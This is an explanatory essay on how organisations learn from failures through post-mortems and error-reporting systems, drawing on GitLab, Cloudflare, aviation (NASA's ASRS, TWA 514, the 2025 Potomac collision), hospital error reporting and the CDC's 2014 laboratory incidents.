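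GitLab also streamed the recovery on YouTube, with about 5,000 people watching at the peak. Sijbrandij did not think this made the recovery faster, although an outside database expert joined the calls and helped. He thought the benefits were sympathy from other programmers, who could see how the mistake had happened, and a warning to other companies. That same week, the database consultancy Brent Ozar Unlimited's *SQL Server DBA’s Guide to the Gitlab Outage* (2017) used the notes to teach other administrators. A developer of PostgreSQL, the database software GitLab used, replied in EDB's *Dataloss at GitLab* (2017) that he had recently fixed a fault that could stall copying between servers, though he couldn't tell whether GitLab had run into it. The publicity also led some people to think, wrongly, that the outage affected every GitLab customer. GitLab still added live broadcasts to its instructions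 for major outages.

### Whether reviews prevent the next failure

GitLab's record is mixed. In May 2015 its site went down for an hour and a half after a backup script apparently froze the disk. In its review, GitLab (2015) wrote that it would like to check its backups automatically "in the future". Twenty months later, its backups were failing and nobody at the company had noticed. The fixes made in 2017 have lasted better. GitLab's current policy requires a full database backup every hour, alerts for missing backups and regular test restores.

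Google's maintenance software once erased the disks of a whole class of machines. A similar incident occurred three years later, and Google credits the repairs from the first post-mortem with "dramatically" reducing the damage. Both cases suggest that completed repairs help, but both companies were judging their own work, and neither could know what would have happened without the review.

Most research looks at what happens between the review and the repair. *Learning From Lessons Learned* (Sillito and Pope, 2024) presents early findings from 13 published incident reports, from companies such as GitHub, Slack and Epic Games, and from seven interviews with engineers and managers. The reports listed 50 lessons, of which 29 came with at least one planned action, though actions for some of the others may have been recorded elsewhere. One interviewee thought it unreasonable to expect a team to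 complete everything it planned in a post-mortem. Another had seen repairs cause new incidents. Sillito and Pope found little sign of any formal process for comparing incidents, so a company could learn a narrow lesson from each outage and miss what the outages had in common.

Their paper begins with a lunch in 2018, where engineers at a large technology company discussed an outage that had affected millions of users. A change to a system's settings had triggered it, and the lesson in the report was that "configuration is code", meaning that such changes need as much care as changes to the software. The engineers agreed that such outages kept happening, and by the end of the lunch they had designed a tool to prevent them, but five years later nobody had started building it.

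The lesson was sound. According to *Cloud Uptime Archive* (2025), configuration errors were the most common cause in failure reports from Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud. Researchers can make such counts only because companies publish their reports. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026), a collection for testing methods of diagnosing outages, contains 950 of these reports.

Anandayuvaraj, Lund and colleagues (2025) expected to find good practice at a national space research centre. For *Learning From Software Failures*, they interviewed ten software engineers there, two of whom were also co-authors, and compared the answers with five earlier interviews in other industries. All ten said that the centre had no formal process for reflecting on failures, and all had met the same kinds of failure repeatedly. They relied on memory, especially that of one senior engineer whom everybody consulted. This engineer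 described a call from a distressed project manager whose satellite would not start. The engineer recognised the fault, because a fix had existed for three months.

Every engineer gave lack of time as a reason. Some also feared that formal reviews would become another bureaucratic meeting. The study shows that failures recur where nobody reviews them systematically, but it had no comparison group with systematic reviews. An earlier interview with an engineer in the car industry suggests that analysis alone may not be enough. The engineer's company had found the same root cause in several analyses but never prioritized the repair.

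According to the engineer Igor Maric, no large, rigorous study has measured how often companies finish the repairs they plan. Maric (2026) nevertheless claims, in *Incident post-mortems that change nothing*, that about half of all incidents repeat problems that companies had already documented and supposedly fixed. The figure comes from a 2022 survey in which some 300 people who work on call classed 48% of incidents as "straightforward and repetitive". The survey doesn't support the claim, because an incident can be repetitive without anyone having reviewed it. Anandayuvaraj and colleagues add that there is no established way to measure the value of a review.

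### Cloudflare's two outages

Cloudflare, a company that carries and protects traffic for many other websites, suffered its worst outage since 2019 on 18 November 2025. Its chief executive published a long account the same day, *Cloudflare outage on November 18, 2025* (Prince, 2025). Prince explained that engineers had changed the permissions on a database, which caused an automatic query to return many lines twice. The repeated lines made a file that Cloudflare sends to all its machines every few minutes, to help them recognise bots, too large for the software reading it, and the software crashed.

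For a while the query produced good files on some runs and bad ones on others, so the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down as well, so the engineers suspected an attack. Prince admitted the mistake, reproduced the chat messages in which the engineers worried about an attack, and blamed no individual. A reader can see why the theory made sense at the time.

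The account ended with four repairs, including adding more "global kill switches", which turn off a faulty feature everywhere at once. Seventeen days later, engineers used an existing kill switch on a kind of rule they had never tried it on, and triggered a bug that had been in the code for years. For 25 minutes, websites accounting for about 28% of Cloudflare's traffic returned errors. GitLab.com was one of them, and GitLab's *Incident Review* (2025) records that its staff identified Cloudflare as the cause within two minutes.

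In both outages a bad change had reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare (2025) wrote that after the November outage it had told customers about plans to prevent this, and that the work would have helped but was not finished. The second outage came seventeen days after the first, which is a short time to rebuild how a global network receives its settings, so it doesn't show that the first review failed. But the four published repairs did not include releasing configuration changes gradually, which by 19 December was the most important part of *Code Orange* (2025), Cloudflare's plan for preventing such outages. Prince had called his list a beginning, but the omission still seems to support Etsy's habit of letting a small group think about fixes for a couple of days.

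The company then stopped other work wherever necessary until the repairs were done. A smaller outage followed on 20 February 2026, while the programme was still running. In spring 2026, Cloudflare's *Code Orange* announced that the work was complete. Configuration changes to the products that handle customer traffic now go out in stages, and AI reviewers check all code against written rules drawn partly from past incidents. More than 200 people had also taken part in an emergency drill. Cloudflare believes these rules would have stopped both outages. It could have learned the main lesson earlier. Maric points out that a single faulty rule spread across its entire network and took it down in July 2019.

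Sillito and Pope came across the same pattern. Planned repairs usually competed with new features, but one company had six linked incidents so severe that reliability took priority over everything else. If this is typical, whether a repair happens may depend more on how severe the failure was than on how well it was analysed.

### Objections from software engineers

Maric calls the usual post-mortem a ritual. In his experience, people care for about three days and then turn to the next deadline, while vague items such as "improve monitoring" sit in a queue until someone closes them. Engineers who see this often enough stop looking for deeper causes. He blames the industry for taking the word "blameless" from safety research and dropping the accountability that came with it. He recommends a rule he once worked under, which required a team to finish each item within two rounds of planning or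 get a director to postpone it in writing. He says that repeat incidents then fell noticeably, but gives no figures. The rule is compatible with a blameless review because it holds people to account for repairs and not for the original error.

J. Paul Reed, who suggested that software teams call their reviews "retrospectives", doubts that any review can be blameless. In TechBeacon's *Blameless postmortems don't work*, he compares the blameless meeting to a holiday dinner at which everyone suppresses their opinions and waits for dessert. He argues that people blame to get rid of discomfort, and that telling them not to blame only makes them polite. He would rather teams admit the urge, let people express it productively and then move past it, which he calls being "blame-aware". PagerDuty, which makes software for on-call engineers, adopts his argument in its guide *The Blameless Postmortem*.

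Reed's claim that people are "hardwired" for blame rests mainly on a TED talk, but his observations are convincing without it. He describes a company whose reviews stayed unhealthy despite its efforts to improve them. A senior vice president held separate weekly meetings where managers had to "take responsibility" for outages, so their teams used the reviews to gather evidence against each other. "Blame-aware" is the more accurate word for what people feel and say in the meeting. "Blameless" is still useful for the promise about what happens afterwards, because GitLab could decide whether to promote team-member-1 even though it could not control what anyone thought of him.

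*Blameful Post-Mortems*, a post on Stay SaaSy, a blog about managing software companies, attacks the method most directly. It argues that every incident is somebody's fault, and mainly the fault of one person or one team. If preventing the incident was nobody's job, the leader who left that gap is at fault. The post says most faults should have mild consequences or none, but an engineer who breaks a ban on releases to look good in a performance review, and takes the site down for two days, should lose their job. Without such consequences, it argues, people may never hear that they need to change. To address the worry that engineers will hide their mistakes, it says the company should make clear that hiding information is itself a reason for dismissal.

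Much of this is James Reason's idea of a just culture under a harsher name. Reason would also punish the engineer who ignored the ban. The rule about leaders is also good, and at GitLab it would have revealed that backup tests had no owner. But the demand for a single culprit does not fit GitLab's failure. One engineer deleted the data, a mail server rejected the warnings about the backups, and testing the backups was nobody's job. A team arguing over which of these was the real fault would have had less reason to look into the other two. Punishing concealment works only if somebody discovers it, and it does not bring out the details that engineers omit without quite lying, such as what they assumed or how tired they were.

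Stay SaaSy argues that an engineer who causes three short outages should look for another job. Such counts need care because, as GitLab points out, the people who make the most mistakes are often those who do the most work. Still, counting can reveal a pattern across incidents that no single review could, and The Friday Deploy suggests looking for one. If one person keeps causing incidents, the problem is probably that person, but if many people make the same mistake, it is probably the system.

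Blamelessness also depends on employees sharing the organisation's goals. *From Comments on Accountability Sinks*, a blog post, gives the example of a government procurement agency, where officials who faced no blame would soon be awarding contracts to their friends and relatives. Software companies rarely have this problem with outages, because their engineers also want the site to stay up.

Stay SaaSy limits its argument to software, where outages are frequent and mostly minor, and the worst likely penalty is having to find another job. It accepts that accidents in aviation and medicine are rare and can kill people, and that someone who made an honest mistake there may need protection from a murder charge before they will say that a wrench felt loose.

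## Aviation and hospitals: protecting people who report errors

American pilots have had a protected way to report their own mistakes since 1976. It was created in response to a crash that an earlier report might have prevented.

On 1 December 1974, TWA Flight 514 was heading for Washington National Airport when crosswinds stopped landings there, and the crew diverted to Dulles. They were 44 miles out, in cloud, when the controller cleared them for the approach. The captain took this to mean they could descend at once to 1,800 feet. He noticed that the chart showed a minimum altitude of 3,400 feet on the way to Round Hill, a point they had not yet reached, but after discussing it with the crew he decided the clearance allowed the lower altitude. The controller thought the pilots were responsible for keeping clear of the ground. The aircraft hit Mount Weather, Virginia, at about 1,670 feet,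 and all 92 people on board died.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) concluded in *Aircraft Accident Report Trans World Airlines, 727-231, Berryville, Virginia* (1975) that the probable cause of the crash was the crew's decision to descend, which resulted from unclear air traffic control procedures.

About six weeks earlier, another crew had made the same descent on the same approach and landed safely. *From There to Here, With Your Support* (1996), an article in NASA's safety bulletin CALLBACK, identifies their airline as United. After landing, the crew realised they had been too low and reported it through a programme United had started that January. Pilots could report anonymously, and the company promised not to punish anyone over what it learned.

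United contacted the tower at Dulles and came to believe that controllers would in future give the clearance closer to the airport and watch the aircraft on radar. It also showed the chart to several of its own pilots. They all read it correctly, so United saw no need to recommend any change to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation and runs air traffic control. United did warn its own crews that being cleared for an approach generally left them "on their own", but TWA's crews had no access to that notice.

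Showing the chart to other pilots was close to Reason's substitution test, but it misled United because pilots on the ground with time to think could read the chart. United needed to know how many would misread it in cloud, after a change of destination, with a controller giving them instructions.

The FAA had less excuse, because both the US Air Force and TWA had told it that pilots could misunderstand the phrase "cleared for the approach". In December 1970 the FAA warned its controllers of some confusion over approach altitudes, but it cancelled the notice six months later. A national reporting system could have passed United's warning on to TWA, but it could not have made the FAA act on warnings it already had.

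### Why pilots report to NASA

Witnesses told the NTSB that people kept quiet about unsafe conditions because they feared punishment, and they asked for a system that gave reporters immunity. The FAA announced one in May 1975, before the NTSB had finished its report. But the FAA could fine pilots and suspend their licences, so a pilot who reported misreading an altitude would have had to trust the agency to honour that immunity.

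The FAA therefore looked for a go-between. It chose NASA because NASA was a respected research organisation with no power to regulate aviation or enforce its rules, according to FAA's *NASA Reporting*. NASA also wanted the reports for its own research on human error. They signed an agreement in August 1975, and the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened on 15 April 1976. The FAA pays most of the costs, but NASA pays the director's salary to protect the system's independence, according to NASA (2017).

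Anyone can send a report, including pilots, controllers, mechanics and cabin crew. The form has a strip at the top for the reporter's identity. NASA's analysts study the report, remove anything that could identify a person or company, and send the strip back as proof of filing. They then destroy the original, as the flight-training company Boldmethod describes. By 1996 the system had handled more than 338,000 reports without breaching any reporter's confidentiality, according to CALLBACK.

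Reporters get two kinds of protection. The FAA may not use the report, or anything derived from it, to discipline anyone, and this applies even to a pilot who admits breaking a rule on purpose. But the FAA may find out about the same event in another way, for instance from radar. In that case it can still record a violation, but under FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), the circular that sets the terms, it will not impose a fine or suspend a licence if all of these conditions hold:

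- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacked the qualifications or competence for the work.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when they became aware of it or should have.

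Reports of accidents and of crimes such as hijacking or drug trafficking get neither kind of protection. NASA tells people not to send them, and forwards any it receives to the authorities with the names still attached.

Most of these terms reflect a just culture's distinction between honest mistakes and deliberate violations. The exclusion of accidents instead depends on the outcome, as the Texas hospital's points table did. If two pilots misread the same chart and one crashes, only the other can use the waiver. The practical case for this exclusion is that investigators will learn of an airliner crash and look into it without a confidential report.

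The waiver was also a compromise with people who thought it too generous. In the late 1970s the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, attacked what he called the system's "blanket immunity" because the agency believed it could no longer enforce its rules properly. The aviation community immediately objected to his proposal, and he softened it.

Many airlines now also run their own reporting programmes. A committee from the airline, the pilots' union and the FAA decides whether to accept each report, and nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline. The committee rejects reports that involve gross negligence, crime, drugs, alcohol or deliberate falsehood.

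### What investigators do after a crash

Accident investigators work under different rules, mainly those in Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on international civil aviation. Under Annex 13, the sole objective of an investigation is to prevent accidents, and any proceedings to apportion blame or liability must be separate. Countries must keep witness statements and cockpit recordings out of those proceedings unless a designated authority decides that the benefits of releasing them outweigh the harm to that investigation and future ones.

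Annex 13 separates the safety investigation from the courts but doesn't stop prosecutions. After a Concorde crashed near Paris in 2000, French safety investigators reported on the causes, while prosecutors brought a case against Continental Airlines because a metal strip from one of its aircraft had burst Concorde's tyre. A court convicted the airline in 2010, and an appeal court overturned the criminal conviction two years later.

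U.S. law bars using any part of an NTSB accident report as evidence in a civil suit for damages over the accident. Without this rule, a jury might treat the board's "probable cause" as a verdict, and the companies involved would have a reason to fight over every sentence of the report during the investigation.

The American rule covers civil suits for damages, not criminal trials. Even in civil suits, lawyers may use individual investigators' factual reports, and investigators may testify about facts but not give opinions. The NTSB also routinely publishes transcripts of its interviews. A pilot who writes to NASA about a near miss therefore has much stronger protection than one who talks to the NTSB after a crash. The NTSB can offer an inquiry by people who cannot fine a pilot, suspend a licence or bring charges, but it can only recommend changes.

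### The collision over Washington in 2025

On the night of 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet collided with an Army Black Hawk helicopter over the Potomac River, killing all 67 people on the two aircraft. The jet was about to land at the airport that Flight 514 had been unable to use, now called Ronald Reagan Washington National.

The controller had asked the jet's pilots to switch to runway 33, which took them across a helicopter route along the river. The helicopter's instructor pilot had told the controller that he could see the jet and would keep clear of it. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter's crew to pass behind the jet, but someone in the helicopter pressed a microphone button for 0.8 seconds and blocked those words. A first story could end there, or with the helicopter's altitude of about 278 feet at the collision, which was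 above the route's 200-foot limit.

The 200-foot limit would not have given much protection. According to the NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), a helicopter flying at that height over the river's east bank would have passed only about 75 feet below a jet on the normal path to runway 33. The NTSB's probable cause begins with the route's position and the FAA's failure to review the route or act on recommendations about it.

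Many people had reported the danger. The NTSB collected records of helicopters and aeroplanes coming close to each other near the airport, though some of the reports may describe the same events.

| Source | Period | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' reports to airline programmes | February 2020 to October 2024 | 85 |
| Controllers' voluntary reports | January 2011 to August 2023 | 26 |
| Controllers' compulsory reports | March 2013 to March 2024 | 90 |
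| Reports to NASA's system | 1988 to 2024 | 33 |
| Army near-miss reports | October 2019 to February 2025 | 0 |
| Radar: less than 1 nautical mile apart sideways and 400 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 15,214 |
| Radar: less than 1,500 feet apart sideways and 200 feet vertically | October 2021 to December 2024 | 85 |

In April 2024 a pilot told NASA about passing roughly 300 feet above a helicopter. Nobody had warned the crew about it, and the pilot suggested keeping helicopters and landing aircraft further apart.

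Hindsight can make the table look more alarming than it did before the collision. The 15,214 encounters made up 1.6% of commercial flights to and from the airport, and the radar data don't show how often the pilots could see each other and were keeping apart by eye, which the rules allowed. The airport also looked fairly ordinary by one common measure, how often the system carried on airliners tells pilots to climb or descend because another aircraft is too close. Relative to the number of flights, this happened less often near Washington than the national average, and the airport ranked 114th of 257. But the system gives no such instructions below 900 feet, so it could not have recorded any where the two aircraft collided.

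The controllers who worked there saw the danger. Homendy (2026) described their warnings in her testimony to Congress, *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*. After a military helicopter and a regional jet nearly collided in almost the same place in 2013, a group of controllers proposed moving or closing that part of the route. They repeated the proposal in later years, and members of the group recalled hearing little about why their superiors had not adopted it. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" for places on the ground.

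The Army's record shows that removing the fear of punishment is not always enough to get people to report hazards. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said investigators had found a generally non-punitive climate in the helicopter units, where people felt comfortable raising concerns. Yet the brigade's pilots had filed no hazard reports in the year before the collision. The pilots did not explain why. Elsewhere, pilots have told researchers that reporting takes too much effort, that they fear the consequences, or that they don't expect it to change anything.

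Some helicopter crews may not have known there was anything to report, because an aircraft that sets off a warning in an airliner may not receive one itself. One helicopter operator changed its procedures after learning that its aircraft had been setting off these warnings.

Confidentiality also made the reports harder to use. Airlines send their reports to a shared analysis programme, which removes the names and gives participants combined figures, but the Army did not take part. PSA, the airline operating the jet, received data from the programme but could not see the FAA's radar measurements of how close aircraft had come. None of these gaps is needed to protect people who report errors, but each exchange of data requires an agreement about who may see what, and nobody had made one that included the Army.

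One of the FAA's computer systems picked out 874 potentially risky encounters near the airport between June 2022 and May 2025, but the agency's reviewers classed none of them as near midair collisions. They had mostly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, but a helicopter could follow the rules on its route and still pass 75 feet below an airliner.

The FAA also had trouble applying just culture to its own staff. Since 2015 the agency has included just culture in its policy for the people it regulates, according to *Trust, but Verify* (Snyder, Wentzel and colleagues, 2025), which proposes a similar approach for laboratories. Homendy reported that some staff in the FAA's own air traffic organisation feared retaliation for raising safety issues. One specialist would not speak to investigators until her retirement was final. At the public hearing, the NTSB had to separate managers from their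 subordinates in case the managers influenced the answers. Controllers at the airport itself said they felt comfortable filing reports, and they had filed 520 voluntary ones on all subjects in under 13 years. Their reports and proposals had reached people who could have moved the route.

### Hospitals after 1999

American hospitals took up aviation's ideas in earnest after *To Err Is Human* (1999), a report by the Institute of Medicine, which advised the US government on health. It estimated that medical errors in hospitals killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year. The report extrapolated these figures from two studies, one in Colorado and Utah and the other in New York. The institute recommended mandatory reporting of deaths and serious injuries, and voluntary, confidential reporting of less serious errors. Soon afterwards, NASA began running a version of its reporting system for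 Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals.

In 2005 Congress passed a law that lets hospitals send reports of errors to approved outside organisations and keeps those reports out of most court cases. The law does not protect the patient's medical record or other original documents. Unlike the FAA's promise to pilots, it does not waive any penalty for a nurse who reports an error.

Surveys suggest that hospitals have become less punitive, but that some staff still fear the consequences of reporting errors. Adamson, Beldham‐Collins and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments*, analysed answers from 94 staff in two linked Australian radiotherapy departments, collected in 2018 and 2019. About 69% said that their department had a no-blame culture, but 20% had experienced or seen negative action after somebody reported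 an incident, and 18% named fear of such action as an obstacle to reporting. None of the 11 doctors who answered named fear, while 14 of the 69 radiation therapists did. The numbers are small, but they suggest that doctors' impressions of the culture may not reflect how safe other staff feel.

The most common obstacle was time, which 31% of people named, and 22% did not know how to use the reporting system or did not understand it. One of the two health districts responded by building an electronic form into the software that its radiotherapy staff already used.

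Bierbaum, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Decades of failure to prevent harm to patients*, interviewed 99 Australian health staff and 11 international experts involved in hospital incident reviews, and surveyed most of them. Their involvement gave them reason to think well of the reviews, and 95% of those surveyed called them valuable, but only 67% agreed that reviews help to avoid unfair blame. In the interviews, people said that blame and reluctance to report persisted in some hospitals despite strong efforts to change this.

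Some of them also said they had come to feel powerless, and had stopped recommending changes to the wider system and proposed weaker, cheaper measures instead. Bierbaum and colleagues conclude from earlier research that decades of reviews have done little to reduce preventable harm. In that case, protecting staff who report errors will help patients only if someone funds fixes for the problems they report.

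### The prosecution of RaDonda Vaught

In December 2017 RaDonda Vaught, a nurse at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville, went to fetch the sedative Versed for Charlene Murphey, a 75-year-old patient who was anxious about a scan. She typed "VE" into a computerised drug cabinet, but the sedative did not appear because the cabinet listed it under its generic name, midazolam. She then used an override that gave her access to more drugs and took out vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles. She missed several warnings, including one on the cap of the vial, and left Murphey unmonitored after the injection. Murphey died the next day.

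Vaught told the hospital what she had done as soon as she realised it. Vanderbilt dismissed her and settled with the patient's family, but did not report the fatal error to regulators as it should have. Federal inspectors came in the autumn of 2018, after an anonymous tip. Prosecutors charged Vaught early in 2019 but never charged the hospital. In March 2022 a jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide and gross neglect of an impaired adult, and the judge sentenced her to three years' probation. She had already lost her nursing licence.

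The prosecution stressed the warnings that Vaught had missed. The defence replied that nurses were routinely using the override at the time because a new records system was causing delays at the cabinets. Both accounts may be right. Under Reason's substitution test, many of her colleagues would probably have admitted to using the override, and fewer to injecting a drug without reading its label. Where her conduct falls on Marx's scale is debatable, and under American law a jury decided the question.

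The American Nurses Association warned that the verdict would discourage nurses from reporting mistakes, but this was a prediction and doesn't show whether they reported less afterwards. Kentucky responded in 2024 with a law that protects health workers from criminal charges over errors, except in cases such as gross negligence or deliberate misconduct. Prosecutors and courts will still have to decide what counts as gross negligence. Dekker objected to the European directive on incident reports for the same reason.

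### England's protected evidence

England modelled its healthcare safety investigator on those in aviation. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body began work in October 2023 under the Health and Care Act 2022. Its investigators can require people to answer questions, and their reports are not allowed to assess blame or liability. The Act makes it an offence to disclose the evidence they gather, including what staff tell them, except in certain circumstances. The body can release evidence to address a serious and continuing safety risk. The High Court can also order a release if it decides that the interests of justice outweigh the harm to future investigations, a balancing test similar to the one in Annex 13.

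On paper, this protects witnesses more strongly than the NTSB does. But it covers few people, because the body investigates only a limited number of problems of national importance, and hospitals review most of their own incidents. An English nurse who gave a patient the wrong drug would normally explain herself to her employer, without this protection.

The body's independence is also in doubt. In July 2025 Penny Dash's review for the government recommended moving it into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. Dash wanted it to remain a distinct unit, but staff would still have to trust part of an organisation that can punish their employer. American pilots' distrust of the FAA suggests that this could be difficult.

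### What aviation has that hospitals lack

Aviation protects people who make mistakes better than hospitals do, but mostly when no one has been hurt. Like Vaught, a pilot whose mistake killed a passenger could not have used NASA's waiver and could be prosecuted. One national regulator issues pilots' licences, so it can promise in advance not to suspend them, and the airline, the union and the regulator sit on the committee that accepts reports. An American nurse may have to answer to her employer, a state licensing board, a prosecutor and the patient's lawyers, and none of them can make promises for the others.

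Aviation also has better evidence than hospitals. A cockpit recorder let investigators establish which words the helicopter crew had failed to hear. The drug cabinet in Nashville recorded what Vaught took out, but nothing comparable recorded what happened beside the patient.

Finally, airlines can't conceal a crash, and the NTSB investigates without being asked. Hospital patients are often seriously ill already, so a death from an error can look like a death from disease. Murphey had come in with bleeding in the brain, and the authorities at first attributed her death to that. The federal inspectors arrived about ten months later, only because someone had tipped them off.

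## The CDC's anthrax, influenza and Ebola incidents, 2014

The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the United States' laboratory safety manual and helps enforce the country's laws on dangerous pathogens. In 2014 it had three accidents in its own high-containment laboratories in Atlanta. Nobody fell ill, and CDC learned of each accident only because somebody noticed something odd. It investigated all three itself and published the reports.

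| | Anthrax | Influenza | Ebola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 5–6 June | Most likely 17 January | 22 December |
| What revealed it | Bacteria grew on test plates that a scientist had meant to destroy | Chickens died at another laboratory | A colleague noticed the wrong tubes in a freezer |
| Discovery | 13 June | 23 May | 23 December |
| Regulators told | 13 June | 9 July | 23 December |
| Public told | 19 June | 11 July | 24 December |
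| People possibly exposed | More than 80 at first, later about 40 | None known | One |

### Anthrax, June

CDC's bioterrorism response laboratory wanted to know whether a new kind of machine could identify anthrax faster than the usual tests. The machine was in a BSL-2 laboratory, so a scientist first had to kill the bacteria in a BSL-3 laboratory. The scientist was fairly new and had never done this procedure with dangerous bacteria.

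According to the agency's report of 11 July (CDC, 2014), the scientist borrowed a method that another CDC laboratory had used on a bacterium that doesn't form spores. Anthrax forms spores, which are much harder to kill. The other laboratory recommended waiting 48 hours to see whether anything grew on the test plates, but after a phone call with a colleague there, the scientist understood that 24 hours was enough. The scientist's own laboratory allowed 24 to 48 hours for a different kind of anthrax sample, so this would not have seemed strange. Nothing had grown after 24 hours, and the samples went to BSL-2 laboratories, where staff wear less protection.

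The scientist then tried to sterilise the test plates before throwing them away, but had trouble opening the door of the sterilising machine and put them back in the incubator. A week later a colleague took them out and found anthrax growing on one. CDC acknowledged that nobody would have discovered the error if the scientist had destroyed the plates as planned. Google's post-mortem template has a section for this kind of luck, headed "where we got lucky".

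CDC's director, Thomas Frieden, told Congress that the agency had recommended antibiotics for 81 people and had decided by 30 June that only about half of them could have been exposed. In *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident*, he explained that even their risk was very small, because the samples that left the laboratory had spent far longer in the chemicals than the one that grew bacteria.

Much of CDC's account is a second story, explaining what the scientist knew, where the method came from and why the choices seemed reasonable. It also explains why the laboratory used a dangerous strain of anthrax when a harmless one would have done. The supervisor thought the machine might respond differently to a harmless strain, although the manufacturer said the machine could not tell strains apart.

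The list of causes is weaker because most of them are things that were missing. CDC's "overriding factor" was the lack of a written study plan approved by senior staff, and other factors included missing procedures and inadequate knowledge of published research. Etsy's facilitators would call these counterfactuals, and would have asked how scientists in that laboratory usually began a new experiment and whether anybody there wrote such plans. CDC instead blamed "a series of failures of one laboratory", though it added that its agency-wide safety policies were also inadequate.

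CDC's public account was simpler than its investigators' findings. According to the Associated Press (2014), the head of an association of public health laboratories thought CDC's first statement seemed to suggest human error and "not a system failure". At the press conference on 11 July, published in the trade magazine ISHN as *CDC chief on recent lab incidents*, Frieden said the root cause was that the scientists had failed to follow a scientifically reviewed protocol. Published research did include reviewed methods of killing anthrax, but CDC's investigators had found that the laboratory had no approved procedure for this kind of sample, and that the scientist "should not have been instructed to proceed" without submitting a plan for review.

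CDC and the Department of Agriculture's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) normally enforce the rules on such organisms together, but APHIS leads the inspections of CDC's laboratories because CDC cannot credibly inspect itself. APHIS inspectors spent almost two weeks on the anthrax incident. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Review of CDC Anthrax Lab Incident* (2014), a briefing for members of Congress, describes their findings. CDC had already admitted that nobody was clearly in charge during the first week, and that some staff learned of the accident by watching colleagues seal off laboratories. The inspectors added that at least some of the people possibly exposed waited five days for an examination. They found anthrax in unlocked refrigerators in an unrestricted hallway, and had to track down missing containers themselves. Frieden replied at the hearing that many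 of the findings concerned procedures for killed anthrax, according to CIDRAP's *Congress probes lapses at high-containment labs*.

### Influenza, January to July

On 17 January, a scientist in CDC's influenza division was growing a mild strain of bird flu, H9N2, and two samples of H5N1, which can kill poultry and people. Some H5N1 got into the H9N2. In March, CDC sent the contaminated sample to a Department of Agriculture laboratory that studies poultry, and chickens there died unexpectedly. The laboratory told the CDC team's leader on 23 May that the sample contained H5N1, and the team confirmed it the same day.

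The news took nearly seven weeks to reach the top of the agency. CDC's *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014) traces its path:

- **23 May.** The team leader decides that no report is necessary, because both laboratories had handled the virus in the right containment. The leader's first worry is that the mistake has wasted a colleague's resources.
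- **23 June.** A second CDC team, which has been working with the same contaminated virus since February without knowing, asks about odd results. The team leader tells the branch chief, who checks that no other team in the branch has used the virus but does not think of the reporting rules.
- **2 July.** The team leader tells the division's director, who asks for more information.
- **8 July.** All those concerned meet, on the first day when everyone is available, and agree to report.
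- **9 July.** The division reports to CDC's internal safety programme, which immediately tells the regulators. CDC's leaders hear the same day.

The scientist described working on the mild strain first, cleaning the work cabinet for half an hour, and then starting on the H5N1. That would have taken at least an hour and a half. Electronic door records and the sign-out sheet showed that this account was wrong, because only 51 minutes, including a shower, had passed between the scientist's last visit to the freezer and leaving the suite. The scientist admitted rushing to a noon meeting but, almost six months later, could not remember any particular shortcut. There were no notes of the work, so CDC could not establish how the contamination happened.

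CDC attributed the contamination to the scientist's failure to follow best practice and the lack of an approved written procedure. Its investigators also described why the scientist was rushing. The division was preparing for a World Health Organization meeting on flu vaccines, for which it usually supplies half to three-quarters of the data, and everyone interviewed in the division mentioned the workload. The investigators recommended dropping less important work, keeping daily records, and separating dangerous strains from mild ones. Unlike a reminder to follow best practice, these changes would help any scientist in a hurry.

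CDC's explanation for the delay is less consistent. It attributed the delay mainly to "a lack of sound professional judgment" and unclear reporting rules. The federal guidance, issued by a programme that CDC helps to run, did not say that an unauthorised transfer counted as a release. The division's flow chart covered only exposure, injury and illness. The team leader had completed the required training, but none of its examples resembled this case.

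The poultry laboratory gave no sign that it planned to report either, and neither the branch chief nor the division's director treated the matter as urgent. By Reason's substitution test, one person's judgement explains little when several experienced people react in much the same way. The silence was still dangerous, because the second team used the stock for a month longer than necessary and CDC had planned to send some to a children's research hospital.

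CDC's remedies for the delay included new training on what to report, drills, and clearer guidance from the regulators. Retraining alone would have treated the team leader as the problem, but clearer guidance also changes the instructions the next team leader will read. Outside CDC, the first story, which blamed individuals, spread more easily. Safety+Health's *Scientist delayed reporting bird flu cross-contamination in lab incident, CDC finds* began with a scientist who had hurried through the work. A reader could easily mistake that scientist for the one who delayed reporting.

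### Ebola, December

The third accident happened during the West African Ebola epidemic, when CDC was testing whether mouth swabs could help diagnose the disease. According to CDC's *Report on the Potential Exposure to Ebola Virus* (2015), a technician in the BSL-4 laboratory took two swabs a day from each infected guinea pig. One went into a tube of liquid that kills the virus and stayed there until a second technician came to process it. The other went into a tube of liquid that preserves the virus, and the first technician was supposed to snap off the swab's handle and freeze the sample. Both liquids were clear, and the tubes were the same size. Only the preserving tubes had a blue cap and a printed label, and the caps were off while the swabs were inside.

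On 22 December, with two colleagues on leave, the first technician worked alone and froze the wrong set of tubes. The second technician mistook the remaining tubes for the safe ones, and their contents went to a BSL-2 laboratory. The next day a scientist noticed that the tubes in the freezer had no labels, phoned the BSL-2 laboratory and told everyone to leave. The CDC monitored the second technician for 21 days. Swabs from the working days before and after the accident contained no detectable live virus, so there was probably none in the samples from that day either.

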